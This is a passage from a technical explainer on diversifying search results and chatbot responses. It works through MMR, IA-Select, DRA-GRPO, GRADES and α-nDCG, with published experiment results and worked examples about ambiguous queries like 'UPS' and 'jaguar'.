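| Relevance and novelty, ρ = 5 | 0.339 | +2.1% |
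| Relevance only, after adding words from the top results to the query | 0.344 | +3.6% |
| Selection using descriptions of the subtopics | 0.416 | +25.3% |

Zhai and colleagues explain that relevant documents tend to overlap with other relevant documents, while irrelevant ones do not. A preference for novelty therefore moves irrelevant documents up the list, as it did with the restaurant menu. They add that MMR and similar methods measure relevance and novelty separately, so a document could rank high if it combined relevant text the user has already seen with a lot of new but irrelevant text.

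The last row of the table uses information that a search engine would not normally have. The researchers ran a separate search for each subtopic's description, then picked documents by how many new subtopics they were likely to cover. Some of the gain may come from the larger pool of documents these searches produced, but the gain is far bigger than any they got by measuring novelty.

### Treating each chosen document as a failure

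Chen and Karger derived their rule, which treats every earlier document as irrelevant, from the goal of finding at least one relevant document. For two documents, the chance of success is

P(first is relevant) + P(first is not relevant) × P(second is relevant, given that the first is not)

Once the engine has chosen the first document, only the last factor depends on the second document, and it is calculated on the assumption that the first has failed. The same argument applies at every later position. Finding the exact best set of ten would take too long, so they too used greedy selection.

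Their engine estimated which words are typical of relevant and irrelevant documents. Each time it chose a document, it added that document to its examples of irrelevant ones, which lowered the scores of others with similar wording. The method has no λ, but the researchers used 150 earlier topics to tune how strongly the examples counted. When they used it to rerank Google's first 1,000 results for "Trojan horse", the top ten covered five interpretations, compared with two in Google's order and three in a ranking by estimated relevance.

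On 249 TREC topics, the share with at least one relevant document in the top ten rose from 79.1% to 83.5%, while the average number of relevant documents in the top ten fell from 3.3 to 2.7. This helps people who need only one relevant document but hurts those who need several. Chen and Karger also tested 50 topics for which two assessors had judged the documents independently. The average number of assessors who found something relevant in the top ten rose from 1.28 to 1.62. This result is the most relevant to serving different people with one list, though the assessors worked from the same written topic and disagreed only about which documents met it.

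On the 20 topics that Zhai and colleagues had used, the method raised subtopic recall in the first ten documents from 0.234 to 0.315. But the plain relevance ranking in the earlier study had reached 0.464, so a better estimate of relevance increased subtopic recall more than this way of diversifying did.

A chatbot could use the same assumption without measuring similarity. The model would write one response, then be instructed to write the best response for a user the first one did not help. The quality of the second response would depend on how well the model guesses what such a user wanted.

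### Spread and coverage in retrieval for language models

MMR is now common in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system gives a language model documents to use in its answers. Two popular software frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, let developers turn it on with a single setting. Researchers had disagreed about whether it helps. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues tested this in *Finding the Right Balance* (October 2026) by giving several selection methods the same pools of candidate passages, so that any difference in results came only from the selection method.

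Their main test used 7,405 questions from the dataset HotpotQA, each of which requires two passages from different articles. Each method selected five passages from a pool of about 100. The baseline took the five with embeddings closest to the question's. The other methods included MMR; Maxmin, which selects passages that are as far apart as possible without regard to the question; and the researchers' own RNG-Score, which penalizes a passage if it lies close to another one that is nearer to the question.

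The researchers measured spread and coverage separately. They measured spread with average distances between passages and the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. Five copies of one passage score 1, and five passages with nothing in common score 5. They measured coverage with metrics such as subtopic recall, which here means the share of a question's required passages that a method found. They then had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, answer the questions from the selected passages.

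| Selection method | Spread (Vendi score) | Coverage (subtopic recall, %) | Answers that exactly match the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest passages | 3.08 | 78.7 | 50.8 |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 3.16 | 78.0 | 50.3 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 3.38 | 72.8 | 47.6 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 3.73 | 58.6 | 41.6 |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 4.00 | 48.1 | 36.4 |
| Maxmin | 3.85 | 45.7 | 36.0 |

As λ fell, MMR's selections became more spread out, covered less of what the questions required and led to fewer correct answers. For example, one question required the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". The baseline returned the Birthday Honours for five years but missed "George V". With λ at 0.5, MMR kept the 1925 list and filled the other four places with more varied articles (Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath), but it also missed "George V". RNG-Score returned "George V" in fifth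 place.

Tuning λ for each question would not have helped much. Brouillette and colleagues calculated that even if someone who knew the right passages had picked the best method and setting for every question, coverage would have improved on only 5.8% of the questions.

The results reversed when the pools contained many near-copies. The researchers made the copies by reordering the sentences in passages, and they made the test deliberately hard by taking half of the copies from the required passages. The copies pushed other passages out of the baseline's top five. MMR began to outperform the baseline when between 0.12% and 0.30% of the pairs in a pool were near-duplicates, or roughly 6 to 15 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 passages. Cutting articles into overlapping pieces, a more natural source of repetition, had a smaller effect in the same direction. With the heaviest overlap, MMR's coverage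 on HotpotQA was 76.6% and the baseline's was 75.0%. On SciFact, a dataset where most queries have only one relevant document, a tuned MMR made no significant difference however many copies the researchers added.

They therefore proposed diversifying only when the Vendi score of the five closest passages is lower than the number of passages the question requires:

| Method | Coverage, no copies | Coverage, most copies | Exact answers, no copies | Exact answers, most copies |
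|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest passages | 78.7% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 41.7% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| Rule that switches between them | 78.7% | 74.3% | 50.8% | 47.8% |

The rule depends on how many passages a question requires. The researchers took this number from the datasets' annotations, but a working system would have to estimate it. The study also excludes tasks where variety is valuable in itself. Each HotpotQA question has one intent that requires two pieces of evidence, so the results do not show that diversifying hurts when users want different things. However, they show that a set's spread is a poor measure of its coverage, which is a problem for anyone who judges a chatbot's responses by how different they look.

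### Lowering the reward for repeated responses

A chatbot that samples many responses and keeps a few is often choosing from a redundant pool, which is where MMR did well. But if all 20 samples for "jaguar" are about cars, MMR will return the most dissimilar responses about cars. Changing the model's training could add responses about other meanings to the pool.

*DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this by modifying group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used post-training method. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each receives a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a math problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less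 likely. This comparison within the group replaces a second model that earlier methods had to train to predict rewards (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*).

Because GRPO rewards only the outcome, it gives no credit for reaching a correct answer in an unusual way. The modified method, diversity-aware reward adjustment (DRA), divides each reward by a measure of redundancy:

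adjusted reward = reward ÷ (1 + sum of the response's similarities to all others in the group)

Suppose a model writes four correct solutions. Three have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the fourth. Each of the three receives a reward of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3), or 0.32, and the fourth receives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 0.53. The average reward is 0.37, so training makes the fourth solution more likely and the other three less likely, although all four are correct. Standard GRPO would get no training signal from this group, because every reward would equal the average.

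Division has an advantage over MMR's subtraction because a response with a reward of zero stays at zero however unusual it is. A wrong answer therefore cannot score higher just by being different, the way the restaurant menu did.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,000 math problems and tested it on five benchmarks. The adjustment raised average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points over GRPO, to 56.7%, and by 2.2 points over a variant called Dr. GRPO, to 58.2%. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the gain over Dr. GRPO was 0.8 points. These gains are modest, and they come from problems with one correct answer, where variety helps by exposing the model to more ways of reaching it. They don't show that a model trained this way would serve more intents.

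The adjustment also doesn't take an intent distribution into account. The researchers describe the sum of similarities as an estimate of how often the model writes responses of a given kind. Dividing by this sum is meant to give common and rare kinds of good response about equal influence on training. If the kinds corresponded to intents, each intent would count equally, as TREC's subtopics did, no matter how many users had it.

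### Telling a rewording from a different answer

MMR and DRA both depend on a similarity measure that rates two versions of the same answer as closer than two different answers. Word counts can fail this test on very simple cases. Take three replies to someone who asks what "UPS" means:

- A: "UPS is short for United Parcel Service."
- B: "UPS is short for uninterruptible power supply."
- C: "It's the parcel company with the brown trucks."

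A and B give different meanings but share four of their seven words, so their cosine similarity is 0.57. A and C give the same meaning but share only the word "parcel", so their similarity is 0.12. If B and C are equally similar to the request, MMR will choose C after A at any λ below 1. The user then sees two responses about the parcel company and none about the power supply.

Embeddings should do better on this example, since their training is meant to place rewordings close together. But they can also place texts close together that a user needs to tell apart. Brouillette and colleagues included ArguAna, a dataset in which each query is an argument and the only relevant document is its best counterargument. The two discuss the same subject, and their embeddings are very close. In a single run, MMR at 0.5 pushed the counterarguments out of the results, and the score on a standard measure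 of ranking quality fell from 38.3 to 0.2 out of 100. A chatbot asked whether to rent or buy a home could have the same problem if its two best responses argued opposite sides in similar terms.

The opposite error is to treat a difference in style as a difference in substance. To show what ordinary rewards miss, Chen and colleagues present two correct solutions to the same sequence problem. One is written as thinking aloud, with corrections along the way, while the other sets out its notation and ends with a check of the result. The researchers call the solutions profoundly different, although both reach the same answer. The article's text labels one of them exploratory, and the figure caption labels the other. The researchers also found that, for most prompts, differences in reward had little or no correlation with distances between embeddings. They conclude that the reward does not capture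 diversity, but the same result would appear if the embeddings mostly reflected differences in style.

No study described here shows how often embeddings make each error. Brouillette and colleagues tested copies with reordered sentences, but they say they did not test paraphrases. They also warn that what a similarity cutoff means depends on which model produced the embeddings. The same difficulty arises with NoveltyBench, where researchers have to decide which sampled answers count as distinct. To test embeddings directly, researchers could collect pairs of responses to the same request, have people label each pair as a rewording or a different answer, and check whether any cutoff separates the two groups. The three replies about "UPS" show that no cutoff on word counts can separate rewordings from different answers in every case.

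Another option is to compare responses by the intents they serve. Santos and colleagues tried this with web pages, replacing each page's words with scores for how well it satisfied each known aspect of the query. The change did not consistently improve MMR. Their simulation suggested that this was because MMR rewards pages for being unlike one another but gives them no credit for satisfying several aspects at once.

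## IA-Select: maximizing the chance that one result satisfies the user

Unlike MMR, the method in *Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) uses information about what people mean by a query. It assumes that a search engine has a list of the query's possible intents and knows what share of users has each one. The algorithm, IA-Select (for "intent-aware"), looks for the set of results that gives a randomly chosen user the best chance of finding at least one useful page.

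Chen and Karger had pursued a similar goal, but their engine inferred relevance from the wording of documents. Agrawal and colleagues represented intents as categories from the Open Directory Project, a public subject directory of the web. These categories are broader than TREC's subtopics.

### The objective

The method needs two kinds of number. P(c|q) is the share of people sending query q who have intent c, and V(d|q,c) is the probability that document d satisfies one of those people. The objective follows in four steps:

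1. Document d fails a user with intent c with probability 1 − V(d|q,c).
2. If documents succeed or fail independently for users with the same intent, the probability that every document in a set S fails is the product of these values.
3. The probability that at least one document succeeds is 1 minus that product.
4. Averaging over the intents, with each weighted by its share of users, gives the probability that the set satisfies a random user.

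In symbols, where Σ adds over the intents and Π multiplies over the documents in S,

P(S|q) = Σ P(c|q) × (1 − Π (1 − V(d|q,c)))

This objective doesn't divide the list in proportion to demand. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of "Flash", which can mean Adobe's Flash player, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in Great Britain. If 60% of users want the software, a proportional list of ten would include six pages about it. But if Adobe's official site comes first and satisfies 90% of those users, the other five pages can help at most the remaining 10% of them, or 6% of all users.

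The objective can also leave out an intent. Suppose 60% of people who type "UPS" want the parcel service, 30% the power supply and 10% the university, and that any page satisfies 80% of the people who want its subject. IA-Select would first choose one page about the parcel service and one about the power supply. A second parcel page would then satisfy another 9.6% of all users (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8), while a page about the university would satisfy only 8%, so a list of three would omit the university. If each page satisfied 90% instead, the university page would take third place, because it would satisfy another 9% of users, compared with 5.4% for a second parcel page. A small error in estimating V can therefore change whether the list includes a page for a minority intent.

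The independence assumption in the second step is a weak point. If two identical pages each have a V of 0.5, the formula gives the pair a 75% chance of satisfying a user, but anyone who found the first useless would find the copy useless too, so an engine would have to remove duplicates beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that one useful page isn't always enough. Someone looking for opinions on a product, for instance, wants several.

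### Why greedy selection works well

Finding the best set is hard even in a simple case. Suppose all intents are equally common and each document either fully satisfies an intent or doesn't satisfy it at all. The task is then to pick k documents that together cover as many intents as possible. This problem, called Max Coverage, is NP-hard, meaning that an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Trying every set of ten from 50 documents requires checking about 10 billion combinations.

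Greedy selection needs only 455 score calculations for the same task. IA-Select keeps a number U(c) for each intent, the share of all users who have that intent and whom no chosen document has satisfied yet. At the start, U(c) equals P(c|q). The algorithm then repeats two operations:

- It scores every remaining document by adding up U(c) × V(d|q,c) over the intents, and picks the highest.
- It multiplies each U(c) by 1 − V(d|q,c) for the document it has just picked.

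A document's score equals the amount that adding it would raise the objective. Choosing a document multiplies each U(c) value by a number between 0 and 1, so the scores of the remaining documents never rise as the set grows. This property, called diminishing returns, makes the objective submodular.

For objectives of this kind, which also never fall when a set grows, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. At any point, adding all k documents of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those documents would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value, which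 is always below 1/e, or about 37%. For a list of five, greedy selection therefore achieves at least 67% of the best value.

Agrawal and colleagues give an example where greedy selection doesn't find the best pair of documents. Two intents are equally common. Document d1 satisfies 80% of users with either intent, d2 satisfies everyone with the first intent and nobody else, and d3 does the same for the second. Greedy selection picks d1 first and satisfies 90% of users after adding either of the others, whereas d2 and d3 together would satisfy everyone. Similarly, a chatbot response that briefly explains both meanings of a request may be the best single response but a poor choice when the chatbot can give two.

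When each document serves only one intent, IA-Select finds the best set for every list length. In other cases, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best possible score unless P = NP, as Neoh, Teh and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback*. The guarantee holds for any values of V, including wrong ones, so it doesn't measure how many real users the list satisfies.

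### A worked example

In the example that Agrawal and colleagues use to illustrate the algorithm, 70% of users have one intent and 30% another. Seven documents serve the larger group. The best, d1, satisfies half of them, d2 satisfies 20%, d3 satisfies 15%, and d4 to d7 satisfy 5% each. Documents d8, d9 and d10 each satisfy 33% of the smaller group. IA-Select chooses five:

| Step | Best remaining document for the larger group | Best remaining document for the smaller group | Choice |
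|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1: 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.350 | d8: 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.099 | d1 |
| 2 | d2: 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.070 | d8: 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.099 | d8 |
| 3 | d2: 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.070 | d9: 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.066 | d2 |
| 4 | d3: 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.042 | d9: 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.066 | d9 |
| 5 | d3: 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.042 | d10: 0.13 × 0.33 = 0.044 | d10 |

The gains add up to 0.630, the probability that the list satisfies a random user. It compares with two simpler lists as follows:

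| List | Larger group satisfied | Smaller group satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA-Select: d1, d8, d2, d9, d10 | 60% | 70% | 63.0% |
| Five best for the larger group: d1 to d5 | 69% | 0% | 48.5% |
| Sorted by P(c\|q) × V(d\|q,c): d1, d2, d3, d8, d9 | 66% | 55% | 62.7% |

The smaller group gets three of the five places because the documents for the larger group quickly become much weaker. The last row shows that most of the improvement comes from knowing the intents and their shares. An engine that sorted documents by their initial scores, without updating them, would fall only 0.3 percentage points short of IA-Select after five results. Updating the scores matters more near the top of the list. After three results, IA-Select has satisfied 52% of users, and the sorted list 46%.

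### Three experiments with the same intents

Agrawal and colleagues compared IA-Select with three unnamed commercial search engines. IA-Select reordered the top 50 results from one of them. A classifier estimated each query's intents, and the researchers calculated V by multiplying the engine's relevance score for a document by the probability that the document belonged to the intent's category. Their main measure, NDCG-IA, scores a ranking separately for each intent and averages the scores, weighting each by the intent's share.

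The first experiment used about 900 queries that the classifier had assigned to at least two categories. IA-Select beat all three engines on NDCG-IA and two similar measures, and its lead on NDCG-IA grew as the list got longer. But the same classifier supplied the intent shares to both the algorithm and the measures, so any list that follows those shares will tend to score well, even if the shares are wrong. The researchers advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They also had no human judgments for some of IA-Select's results and filled the gaps with labels drawn at random from the overall distribution of judgments.

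To check for this circularity, they recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of 200 queries, seven workers each chose the category they most closely associated with the query, then rated results from IA-Select and one engine with that category in mind. The workers disagreed on the category for more than 70% of the queries. The workers' choices, rather than the classifier's estimates, determined the weights in the measure.

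| Results counted | Search engine | IA-Select | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.872 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.858 | 0.868 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.866 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.860 | 0.869 | 0.009 |

IA-Select still won by small margins. Variety can't explain all of its advantage, because it led even when only one result was counted. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the engines often failed to put a page from the most popular category first. They attribute the wider gap at two results to the engines' tendency to show two pages from the same site at the top, which workers often disliked.

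The check only partly removed the circularity. Workers could choose only among the three categories that the classifier ranked as most likely, so an intent the classifier missed could not lower IA-Select's score. The researchers acknowledged this and said that choosing from the whole directory would have been too demanding.

A third experiment combined the workers' intent shares with the relevance judgments from the first experiment. IA-Select again scored higher than the three engines. Together, the experiments give reasonable evidence that the method tolerates errors in the shares, but little evidence about how it performs when the list of intents is incomplete.

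### Several independent samples

A language model can use the same objective, with written responses taking the place of documents. Let p_c be the probability that one sampled response satisfies a user with intent c. For k independent samples, the probability of satisfying a random user is

Σ P(c|q) × (1 − (1 − p_c)^k)

Researchers who test models on mathematics and programming use a measure of the same form, called pass@k. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines it as the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The formula above averages over intents instead of problems, and weights each intent by the share of users who have it.

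The standard way to estimate pass@k can also estimate how often a group of k responses will cover a given intent. If c of n samples succeed, the estimate is 1 minus the share of k-sample groups that contain no success, or 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if four of 20 responses to "UPS" are about power supplies, a random group of five will include at least one of those four 72% of the time.

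Problems differ from intents because each problem has its own prompt, so a model can in principle solve all of them on every attempt. Users with different intents send the same prompt. If each response serves only one intent, serving one intent more often means serving another less often, so even a perfect model cannot make every p_c equal 1.

The formula also overestimates the chance of success when users with the same intent want different things. Suppose half the users who mean the car by "jaguar" want prices, half want reliability reports, and the model always writes about prices. Then p_c for the car is 0.5, and the formula gives four samples a 94% chance of satisfying a user who means the car. The actual chance is 50%, because all four samples fail the users who want reliability reports.

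### The best sampling rate

How often should a model choose each intent if users will see k independent samples? The following derivation is this text's own. Suppose 70% of users have one intent and 30% another, and each response fully satisfies exactly one group. If a response serves the larger group with probability r, the chance of success is

0.7 × (1 − (1 − r)^k) + 0.3 × (1 − r^k)

For a single response, this equals 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest when r is 1. The model should always serve the majority. For two or more responses, setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

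0.7 × (1 − r)^(k−1) = 0.3 × r^(k−1)

and therefore

r = 1 / (1 + (3/7)^(1/(k−1)))

| Responses, k | Best rate for the larger group | Success at the best rate | Success at a rate of 0.70 | Success at a rate of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

With two samples, the best model chooses each intent in proportion to the share of users who have it. With more samples, it should choose the intents more evenly, since users with the majority intent are already almost certain to get a suitable response. The last column uses the rate that post-training produced in the illustration based on Cooper's numbers. A model this concentrated on one intent gains very little from extra samples.

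A theorem in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) leads to the same rate. It sets an upper limit on how confident a model should be in its top answer when it has N attempts, and the limit falls as N grows. With only two possible answers, the limit becomes the formula for r, which again gives 0.57 for four attempts.

They also showed that ordinary training can push a model past this point. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model to answer mathematics problems without showing its reasoning. Between the first and fourth passes through the training data, pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model had become more confident in its preferred answers, many of which were wrong. Wrong answers are a different problem from neglected intents, but the effect on repeated sampling is the same.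 To fix this, they trained directly for success over many attempts. Later work on set-level rewards applies this idea to several answers at once.

### Choosing the responses together

In the two-intent example, two responses chosen together satisfy everyone because each serves a different group. Four independent samples satisfy only 94% of users on average, even at the best rate, and seven are needed to exceed 99%. The comparison favors joint choice because it assumes that the intents are known and every response is perfect. But independent sampling does waste responses, because nothing prevents the model from serving the same group twice.

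One way to choose answers jointly is to have the model write the whole set in one response. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking a model for as many valid answers as possible in a single prompt produced a more diverse set than generating one or two answers at a time. The model can take its earlier answers into account when it writes the next one in the same response.

Another way is to sample a large pool of responses and select from it. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) does this with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favors sets of good responses whose embeddings point in different directions. For two responses of quality a and b whose embeddings have cosine similarity s, the weight of the pair is a × b × (1 − s²). At equal quality, a pair with a similarity of 0.3 is nearly five times as likely to be selected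 as a pair with a similarity of 0.9.

The method improved the trade-off between precision and recall on Ambrosia, a dataset of ambiguous questions that models must turn into database queries. On school mathematics problems, it increased diversity but left pass@k about the same. Like MMR, it depends on embeddings to tell intents apart and doesn't account for how many users have each one. The greedy version has a far weaker guarantee than IA-Select. For sets of five, its result can score as low as 1/14,400 of the best possible on the method's own measure, although typical results may be much closer.

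### Choosing models instead of responses

In 2026, Neoh and colleagues applied greedy coverage to choosing models for an organization that can run only a few. Each task corresponds to an intent, and a committee of models covers a task if at least one member solves it. Adding a model helps only on tasks that the current committee fails, so their algorithm tests new candidates on those tasks alone, which saves model calls.

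They tried it with 89 candidates on 1,976 questions in Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Thai. The candidates were five language specialists, each with up to 20 versions of its instructions. On 494 questions held back for testing, the committees answered the following shares correctly:

| Committee size | Greedy coverage | Individually strongest candidates | Best possible committee in hindsight |
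|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.3% | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| 5 | 73.7% | 61.4% | 80.0% |
| 7 | 79.3% | 65.2% | 85.4% |

Seven of the most accurate individual candidates did barely better than three complementary ones. The top five were all versions of the same Japanese specialist, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Greedy selection reached about 93% of the best possible result, well above the guaranteed 63%. Two other greedy methods did about as well as the researchers' own, which suggests that most of the benefit came from selecting for coverage.

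Counting a task as solved when one member gets it right assumes that someone can recognize the right answer. Neoh and colleagues mention a scientist who asks several models for hypotheses and might believe a plausible wrong one. This is less of a problem for ambiguous requests, because a person who typed "jaguar" can tell immediately whether a response is about the kind of jaguar they meant, though not whether its facts are correct.

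In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used coverage to represent people instead of tasks. They analyzed about 89,000 votes from Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. Arena combines users' votes into one global ranking. The researchers made 388 more rankings from subsets of the votes, grouped by language and type of task, and greedily picked a few that together predicted as many votes as possible. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same level of confidence. A set of six models covered twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking.

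The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicts it with enough confidence, and nobody has to know in advance which one. Two confident rankings in exactly opposite orders could cover nearly every vote, even if people had voted at random. Votes were much more consistent within a single language, which is stronger evidence of real differences. The result for models is also indirect, because each voter compared only two models and the researchers inferred the rest from rankings that fitted the vote. Arena also doesn't record who cast each vote, so one person may count many times.

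### Selection without a list of intents

IA-Select needs an intent distribution, which chatbot developers seldom have. A possible substitute is the model's own pool of responses. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, take this approach to decide which responses to keep as training data. They argue that training on a single response per prompt hides other valid answers, so they keep several. Their selector, GRADES, gives each response i in the pool a quality score q_i and looks for the set S with the highest value of

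F(S) = Σ q_i^α × max (q_j^α × similarity(i, j))

The sum runs over every response i in the pool, and the maximum over the chosen responses j. The exponent α sets how much quality matters. Researchers call this a facility-location objective because it resembles placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Here, the customers are all the responses in the pool, chosen or not. The objective is submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies again.

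Suppose a pool contains 18 equally good responses about the car and two about the animal, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. GRADES first picks a response about the car, which represents 18 members of the pool. A second car response would represent no additional members, while an animal response would represent two, so GRADES picks an animal response next. The number of responses in each group takes the place of P(c|q), although it reflects how often the model writes about a meaning, not how many users want it. Like MMR, GRADES cannot add a meaning that the pool lacks.

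Amin and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 to compare GRADES with choosing responses at random and choosing those with the highest reward. Models trained on randomly chosen responses best fitted held-out reference responses. Choosing by reward gave the highest rewards but the lowest diversity and the worst fit. Models trained on GRADES's choices came closest to covering the different reference responses. The researchers caution that the guarantee concerns their formula, and that it helps only if the similarity measure distinguishes the kinds of answer that matter.

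*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) shows how much a selector can lose when it doesn't know what it should cover. The researchers had a language model propose criteria for grading reports on company acquisitions and similar business checks. For each of four test tasks, the model produced 336 to 478 criteria, which the researchers compared with the 58 to 73 that experts had written.

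| Criteria selected | Expert criteria covered without seeing the experts' list | Expert criteria covered by greedy selection that sees the list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The full pool covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria, and the greedy method had found all of those by 60 selections. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that ranking limited the quality of the final list more than generation did. They used a language model to judge which criteria matched and did not check its decisions with people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is very large on all four tasks.

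The size of the gap also depends on an unusual ranking rule. The rule that did not use the experts' list scored each criterion by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbors in the pool. It therefore favored criteria that the model had repeated in many forms, which is almost the opposite of what MMR does. The researchers suggest trying a rule that rewards coverage, such as the one in GRADES, but they did not test one. No real system could match the greedy method in the table, because that method uses the answers to choose.

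In their generation experiments, asking the model to search the source documents in a new way, such as by going through each contractual obligation, raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points. Producing more criteria with the existing methods raised it by at most 1.5 points. A chatbot developer who wants more intents in the pool may likewise do better by prompting the model with different possible readings of a request than by drawing more samples from the same prompt.

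## α-nDCG: scoring a list for relevance, coverage and repetition

Clarke and colleagues proposed α-nDCG in 2008. It combines how much a list covers, how early it does so and how often it repeats itself into a single score, which researchers can use to compare IA-Select's lists with those of other methods. Coverage alone would not distinguish between two lists of ten results that cover the same intents, even if one opens with a useful result and the other with seven irrelevant pages.

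α-nDCG modifies an older measure by Järvelin and Kekäläinen, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). nDCG gives each result a gain for its relevance, reduces the gains of results further down the list, adds them up and divides the total by that of the best possible list. Clarke and colleagues kept all of this except the gain.

### From nuggets to gains

In α-nDCG, a user's need and a document's content are each a set of nuggets, and the document is relevant if the two sets share at least one. A nugget might be a fact about power supplies, a form for tracking packages, or the fact that the page is the University of Puget Sound's home page. The same formula can therefore handle both facts about one subject and entirely separate intents.

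Assessors read each document and mark the nuggets they find. Since assessors make mistakes, Clarke and colleagues assume that a marked nugget is really there with probability α, and that an unmarked one is always absent. Suppose assessors have marked the same nugget in r earlier documents. The user still lacks it only if all r marks were wrong, which has probability (1 − α)^r. If γ is the probability that the user wants any particular nugget, then the probability that document k is relevant, given everything above it, is

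1 − Π (1 − γα(1 − α)^r)

where Π multiplies over the nuggets marked in the document, each with its own r. Multiplying this out and keeping only the largest terms leaves γα times a sum. The factor γα is the same for every document, so they drop it and define the gain as

G(k) = Σ (1 − α)^r

With α at 0.5, a nugget adds 1 to the score the first time it appears, 1/2 the second time and 1/4 the third. With α at 0, repetition is not penalized, and the gain is the number of nuggets in the document. With α at 1, only the first appearance counts.

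The simplification works well when each nugget is unlikely to be what the user wants. For a document with two new nuggets and an α of 0.5, the exact probability is 0.0975 when γ is 0.1, and the simplification gives 0.1. When γ is 1, the exact probability is 0.75 and the simplification gives 1. The gain therefore overstates the value of documents that contain many nuggets the user probably wants.

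### The cruise line example

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the measure with a topic from a TREC question answering test, "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)". It came with six questions, such as which company tried to take over NCL in 1999 and what the line's private island is called. They used the topic's name as a query on a collection of newspaper articles and treated each question as a nugget. These are the first eight articles, in the order the search engine returned them, with α at 0.5:

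| Position | Article | Questions it answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Two new ones, including the takeover | 2 |
| 2 | b | The takeover, for the second time | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | The takeover, for the third time | 1/4 |
| 4 | d | None | 0 |
| 5 | e | Two new ones, including the names of ships | 2 |
| 6 | f | Ships, for the second time | 1/2 |
| 7 | g | The private island | 1 |
| 8 | h | Ships, for the third time | 1/4 |

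The next step divides the gain at position k by log₂(1 + k), to reflect the effort of reading that far. The divisors for the first three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the running totals are 2, 2.315 and 2.440.

The best order starts with a, e and g, which together answer every question that any of the articles answers. Their gains are 2, 2 and 1, and the running totals are 2, 3.262 and 3.762. Dividing the actual totals by these totals gives α-nDCG scores of 1 for the first result, 0.710 for the first two and 0.649 for the first three. The score then falls to 0.614 after the useless fourth article and rises to 0.771 when article e appears. If α were 0 instead of 0.5, the score after three results would be 0.832, because the two extra articles on the takeover would each earn a full point.

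Finding the ideal order is NP-complete, so Clarke and colleagues approximate it by greedy selection. They give a perfect score to any search engine that beats this approximation.

### A search technique that looked better without α

To test the measure, the researchers turned 75 topics from TREC's 2006 question answering track into queries, with an average of 17 nuggets each. The official judgments were incomplete, so they added text patterns to spot likely answers. On documents that assessors had already judged, the patterns found 99% of the answers, but only 36% of the matches were correct. The researchers suggested that an α of 0.36 might suit such data.

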